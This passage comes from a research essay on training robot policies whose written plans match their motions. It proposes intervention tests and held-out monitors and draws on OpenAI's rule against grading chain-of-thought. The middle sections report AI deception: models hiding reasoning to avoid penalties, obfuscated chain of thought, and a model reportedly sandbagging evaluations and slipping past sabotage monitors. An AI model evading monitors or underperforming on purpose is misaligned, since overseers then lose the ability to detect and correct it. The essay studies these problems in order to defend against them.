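| Policy | Text and motion agree | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 25 points |
| Task reward only | 65% | 25 points |
| With consistency reward, if the motion learned to follow the text | 90% | 55 points |
| With consistency reward, if the text learned to follow the motion | 90% | 25 points or fewer |

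The edit effect can distinguish the last two outcomes even though agreement can't. A mixture is quite likely in practice. The edit effect might rise in scenes with several good options and stay flat where the image leaves only one, so the experiment should include both kinds of scene and report them separately.

Two more policies would help interpret the numbers. One would have a frozen text generator, as in CoRAct, so that the consistency reward could change only the motion. The other would write its text after choosing its movement. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) already tests this order, and reports that reasoning before acting can make stronger robot policies worse. Text written afterwards can't influence the movement it describes, so this policy's agreement score would show how high agreement can get when only the text is adjusted to match. If it also reached 90%, a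 score of 90% would not be a sign that a robot follows its plan.

The measurements themselves would take fairly little compute. The whole Melbourne study took about 140 hours on single GPUs. With 600 attempts per condition, as in that study, the difference in edit effect between two policies would have a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points, not counting variation between tasks and between training runs. That is small enough to detect the 30-point gap in the table, but not a 5-point gap.

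Among existing policies, the closest match is a pair from Foutter and colleagues, one trained with Pinocchio and the other with the trajectory reward alone. They have similar trajectory errors but different levels of agreement. Running Foutter and colleagues' text swaps on both, with the controls above, would come close to the missing experiment without training anything new. Other existing models are less closely matched, because those in NVIDIA's ablation differ in skill and the two Alpamayo models that Nguyen and colleagues compared differ in more than their rewards.

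## Keeping checks out of training and holding some back

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so developers have to decide how to use their consistency checks without knowing how rewarding agreement affects the text. Language-model developers face a similar choice about written reasoning. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI released guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines recommend giving automated graders, which score the model's attempts, no access to its step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade the monitors that read it.

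The concern, as the experiment by Baker and colleagues showed, is that a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by leaving things out. Under OpenAI's rule, a monitor may read the reasoning and raise an alarm, but its verdict doesn't enter the reward. The equivalent for a robot policy is to keep measuring whether the stated plan and the motion agree, without rewarding agreement.

### OpenAI's experience with the rule

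Developers can break this rule by accident. Graders had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI disclosed this on May 7, 2026, and the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to a news post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agrees with its analysis.

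Robot developers could easily make the same mistake. A policy's text and movement often form one sequence of tokens, so a developer who sends the whole output to a vision-language judge sends the text too, even if the judge is supposed to grade only the driving. A program that computes ADE doesn't have this problem.

The rule may also not be enough even when developers follow it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations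 without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths.

The cause of the decline is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. But the safety experts it interviewed worried mainly about the precedent for later models, and didn't claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Astra may also be better at controlling its text because it is more capable. Without a comparable model trained with graders that read the reasoning, the decline doesn't show that the rule is useless.

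OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore apply mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. Braking for a visible cyclist is such a task, so the part of Astra's behavior that worries OpenAI is also the most relevant to driving policies.

Lower monitorability makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol did. OpenAI presents this, along with other evaluations, as evidence of better alignment, and it may be right. But if a monitor detected 80% of one model's misbehavior and 40% of another's, the second model would get half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. A robot developer who sees fewer reported mismatches after training also can't tell from the count alone whether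 mismatches fell or detection got worse.

### Training on outputs alone still changes the text

A grader can affect text that it never receives, because the GRPO update multiplies the text term and the motion term by the same advantage, whatever the reward was for. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that language models' reasoning can become misleading even when the grader never receives it.

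Suppose a judge sees only video of a drive and marks down a car that rushes through a traffic light. When the policy writes "speed up to beat the light", it then accelerates hard, and the judge marks it down 60% of the time (the numbers here are invented). When it writes "keep pace with traffic", it accelerates slightly less, still gets through, and is marked down 20% of the time. Training will make "keep pace with traffic" more common, so the real reason will appear less often in the text, even though no grader has read it.

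Text can also change because the network uses the same weights for words and movement. An update that makes braking more likely in a scene may make sentences about braking more likely too. No published robot study appears to have measured how strong this effect is.

Even so, leaving agreement out of the reward makes an important difference. Take Policies A and B from the braking scene again, and suppose that each writes "brake" with probability p = 0.4. The average gradient on the text is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected reward between writing "brake" and writing "go":

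| Reward | Policy A (ignores its text) | Policy B (follows its text) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for agreement | 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.216 | 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.95) = 0 |
| 1 for braking | 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.95) = 0 | 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.216 |

If a policy ignores its own words when it acts, rewarding agreement between words and motion changes the words to fit the motion, which produces rationalized text. A reward for braking changes the words only if they affect the braking. This difference is the clearest argument for applying OpenAI's rule to robots, although the calculation leaves out the effect of shared weights. The drawback is that Policy A, if rewarded only for braking, would still write "go" in 60% of its attempts while it braked.

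### RoboAlign: a reward without an agreement term

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAlign*, trained a vision-language model to reason in text and then output robot movements, without rewarding agreement between the two. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.28 million examples, then applied GRPO to another 12,800 with the reward

r = (r_f + r_a) / 2

Here r_f is 1 if the output has the required format, with the reasoning and the answer each inside their own markers, and 0 otherwise. The other term, r_a, is the share of the reference movement tokens that the model gets right before its first mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the model got the first two of five tokens wrong and the last three right, so r_a was 0 and the total reward was 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so a model could write "move left", output the correct tokens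 for moving right, and receive the full reward of 1.

The reasoning still changed. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote in general terms that the robot should approach a cloth, grasp it and move it. Afterwards, it described aligning the gripper with the cloth and then closing the gripper, and sometimes mentioned the gripper's current position. Its responses stayed about the same length on average. We would expect this change if detailed text made the right movement more likely, as in Policy B, but shared weights could have the same effect. Kim and colleagues didn't edit the text to test which explanation was right.

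Average success on the four LIBERO task sets rose from 78.7% to 86.8%, mostly because of LIBERO-Goal, where it rose from 59.0% to 87.2%. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for choosing the right description of a movement, such as "move right", instead of the right movement tokens. That version averaged 83.6%. It did slightly better than the token version on LIBERO-Goal but much worse on long tasks, with 58.2% against 70.0%.

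So a developer can use reinforcement learning to improve robot performance without rewarding agreement between the text and the movement. *RoboAlign* is weaker evidence about the text itself, because the researchers never measured how often the two matched. Before the LIBERO tests, they also froze the model and attached a new action decoder that takes the model's internal states as input. The gains may therefore come from better internal representations of the scene, with the text contributing little when the robot moves.

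### What it costs to leave agreement unrewarded

A mismatch between plan and motion is dangerous in itself. A safety driver who reads "slow down for the cyclist" has less reason to take over, and loses time if the car then speeds up. An operator who corrects a robot arm through its text needs the arm to do what the text describes. Rationalized text at least accurately describes the coming movement, so for these people it can be better than text that doesn't match.

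Keeping the consistency reward out of training may do less harm than the large difference in NVIDIA's ablation suggests. Adding the reward improved both agreement and trajectory error, but the version without it had no reward for good driving either. A direct reward for matching the human trajectory might have brought much of the same improvement.

Foutter and colleagues' results allow a fairer estimate, because their comparison policy had a reward for trajectory accuracy. On German roads, leaving out Pinocchio's reward lowered agreement between trajectory and labels by about nine percentage points, but also slightly reduced trajectory error. If the judge's verdicts are right, that is about nine more mismatches in every hundred outputs, which is a lot for a car.

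Developers can handle some of these mismatches while the robot is running. A rule that compares meta-actions needs little computation and could trigger a warning or a cautious fallback when the words and the trajectory disagree. But resampling the text until it matches, or retraining the whole policy on the outputs that passed, would bring back the pressure to match that developers had removed from the reward.

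The downside also depends on what the text contains. For CoRAct's numerical movement commands, rewarding agreement while keeping the text frozen carries little risk of rationalization, and it greatly improved gripper control. When a sentence gives a reason, the benefit is less certain because the reason can't be confirmed from the motion. Developers could reward agreement on the movement alone and hide the stated reason from every grader. This would remove the direct pressure on the reason, although the reason could still change along with the rest of the text.

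### How to hold a check back

Developers who do reward agreement need another way to find out what the reward has taught. A held-out monitor is a check that they never use for training or for choosing between trained models. Its value depends on how much it differs from the check used in training, and there are several ways to separate them:

- **Source of labels.** If a language model labelled the examples for the training check, people should label those for the held-out check, or a program should compute the labels from recorded speed and steering.
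- **Model family.** The two checks should not use models from the same developer, or a small model trained on a larger one's verdicts. Foutter and colleagues' use of Gemini on both sides of their test shows the problem.
- **Inputs.** If the training check receives a plot of the planned trajectory, the held-out check could use what the wheels or the gripper actually did.
- **Kind of test.** At least one held-out measurement should be an intervention test, because every check that only compares text with motion will pass a good rationalization.

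These separations reduce the chance that both checks make the same mistake, but don't rule it out. Human labellers and a language model may both accept "slow down for the cyclist" because it sounds sensible. Before training starts, developers should test the held-out check on pairs they have deliberately matched or mismatched. If it can't distinguish the two, they can learn very little from a flat score later.

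OpenAI's monitoring also draws on different kinds of evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activations at every token, and automated investigators that then examine its actions and any available reasoning. A robot developer could similarly use a probe on the action decoder to estimate whether the van or the cyclist is affecting the braking. But if the developer then used the probe's result as a reward, the probe would no longer be a held-out check.

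Choosing a model by its held-out score also means that score is no longer an independent check. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good versions during training, each with a true agreement rate of 60%, and tests each on 1,000 scenes. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten will be about 2.4 points above the true rate on average, and the developer will report an improvement that is due only to chance.

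Repeated testing has a similar effect. If each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing, and the developer retrains and retests until one passes, the chance that a bad policy gets through within ten attempts is about 40%. Deciding once not to release a policy because of its score barely weakens the check. Changing the training in response to a poor score and then rerunning the same check weakens it more, because the score has now influenced the policy. After that, the developer should move the check into the ordinary development tests and replace it with one that nobody has used.

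Developers therefore need several checks in reserve, and a test run throughout training can't serve as the final held-out test if they make changes based on its results. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This is a sensible way to find problems early, but the pre-deployment evaluation is more informative if it includes tests the training team hasn't worked with.

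Publishing a test lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but the test can then end up in training data, so developers also need private tests. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results, though some of the evaluations rely on private or restricted data.

A held-out check is harder for the developer to tune against if an outside group runs it. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. A similar rule would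 be useful for a held-out monitor, because a developer that can suppress results could run several monitors and publish only the best result.

In robotics, *PearlVLA* (Yang and Shan, 2026) follows part of this procedure. Its policy refines a plan made of internal vectors, not words, and reinforcement learning rewards changes to the plan whose predicted results look like progress on the task. The researchers keep several measurements out of the reward "to detect proxy exploitation", meaning gains in the predicted score that don't correspond to better behavior. One measures how sensitive the final action is, which is close to an intervention test for a plan without words. But these measurements are meant to guide training, so they would have to be kept separate from any final test.

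### Reading the results together

A hypothetical driving policy's score on the training check rises from 0.62 to 0.85 during reinforcement learning. These two scores match NVIDIA's ablation, but the other numbers are invented. Before training, the policy scores 0.60 on a held-out check, and its edit effect, measured as in the experiment proposed earlier, is 25 percentage points.

| Held-out check | Edit effect | Most likely explanation |
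|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.62 | 25 → 26 points | The policy learned to satisfy the training check |
| 0.60 → 0.81 | 25 → 26 points | Words and motion match more often, but the text has no more influence than before |
| 0.60 → 0.81 | 25 → 50 points | The motion learned to follow the text |
| 0.60 → 0.62 | 25 → 50 points | The text has more influence, but the held-out check may be missing the improvement |

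In the first row, the training score rose by 23 points while the other two measurements barely moved. Vague text could produce this pattern. If 23 of every 100 outputs changed from a specific but mismatched plan to "proceed with care", and that phrase passed the training check, the training score would rise from 0.62 to 0.85. Both versions would fail a held-out check that requires the text to name a movement. With 1,000 scenes per test, a 2-point difference could be due to chance, and so could a 1-point change in the edit effect. The developer should read some of the outputs that pass only the training check, and shouldn't claim that the policy has become more consistent.

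The second row would justify a claim about consistency but not about faithfulness, so an operator shouldn't expect to steer the car by editing its text.

Only the result in the third row supports the claim that developers usually want to make. Even then, the developer needs a comparison policy with a similar success rate, to rule out the possibility that the trained policy only became more skilled. The result in the fourth row is a reason to inspect the tests. For example, the edited scenes may be easier than the ordinary ones, or the policy may follow its text closely but often write plans that it can't carry out.

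### A robot case in which two measures diverged

In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to match its movements to a video plan. Their policy is a world-action model, which generates a short video of what should happen next along with the movements to make it happen. After supervised training, 50% of the generated videos showed a completed task, but when a separate world model predicted the results of the movements, at most 13% of its predictions showed one.

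The researchers froze both the part that generates the video and the separate world model, then trained only the part that generates the movements. One reward was for agreement between the two videos:

r_traj = −average over frames of (imagined frame − predicted frame)²

The difference is averaged over all the pixels. The other reward compared the last predicted frame with a picture of the completed task. Because the video generator was frozen, training couldn't raise the first reward by making the generator predict something easier.

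On a real arm, average success over four tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The arm closed a laptop in 68% of attempts, up from 22%, and stacked four cups in 83.3%, up from 33.3%. These results strongly support rewarding agreement when the plan is better than the motion. The reward worked even on two tasks where its distributions for successful and failed attempts overlapped heavily.

For the laptop task, Qiao and colleagues also tracked training with a classifier that judged from the last predicted frame whether the laptop was closed. They tried each reward alone and both together. In all three cases, the reward kept rising while the classifier's estimate of success peaked around updates 9 to 11 and then declined. Anyone tracking only the reward would have concluded that the policy was still improving.

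The decline doesn't prove that the policy got worse. The researchers suggest that it had begun to produce movements that the frozen world model was less suited to predicting. Or the policy may have found movements that made the pixels match better without closing the lid, since a nearly closed laptop may look much like a closed one in most of the image.

The classifier and the reward are different kinds of test, but both use frames predicted by the same world model, so neither can settle whether the late decline is real. If the world model wrongly predicts that a push closes the lid, both can be wrong. Tests on the real arm provide evidence that training helped overall, but the paper doesn't give real success rates at different updates. Running the policies from update 10 and the end of training on the real laptop would have shown whether the decline was genuine.

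The classifier could also have helped the researchers decide when to stop training. But if they had stopped because its score peaked, that score would no longer have been an independent estimate of success, and they would have needed the real arm or another check to measure the result.

### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies change what the policy learns, while others only provide information about it:

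| Remedy | What it prevents | What it only detects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for agreement | Direct pressure to fit words to motion | Nothing | More mismatches may remain |
| Reward with the text frozen | Changes to the text | Nothing | The motion may learn to follow wrong plans |
| Check while the robot runs | Some mismatched movements, if a fallback is available | Other mismatches | Delay and false alarms |
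| Held-out agreement check | Nothing | Gains that only the training check registers | New labels or judges, and replacements after use |
| Intervention test | Nothing | Whether the motion follows changed text | Extra runs, and scenes with at least two safe options |

Removing the reward for agreement is the easiest option to implement, but neither that nor freezing the text can fix rationalizations that are already present after supervised training.

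Developers can keep measurement costs down by checking only a sample. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's live monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, because it has to follow everything the models do with tools. A held-out check only has to run on a few thousand scenes before and after training. Human labels would probably cost more than the computing, and for an intervention test, most of the work is finding scenes where the robot could safely take either of two actions.

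When a held-out check finds a problem, the developer still has to change the reward, freeze the text or stop presenting the text as an explanation, and then measure again with a check that wasn't used to make that decision.
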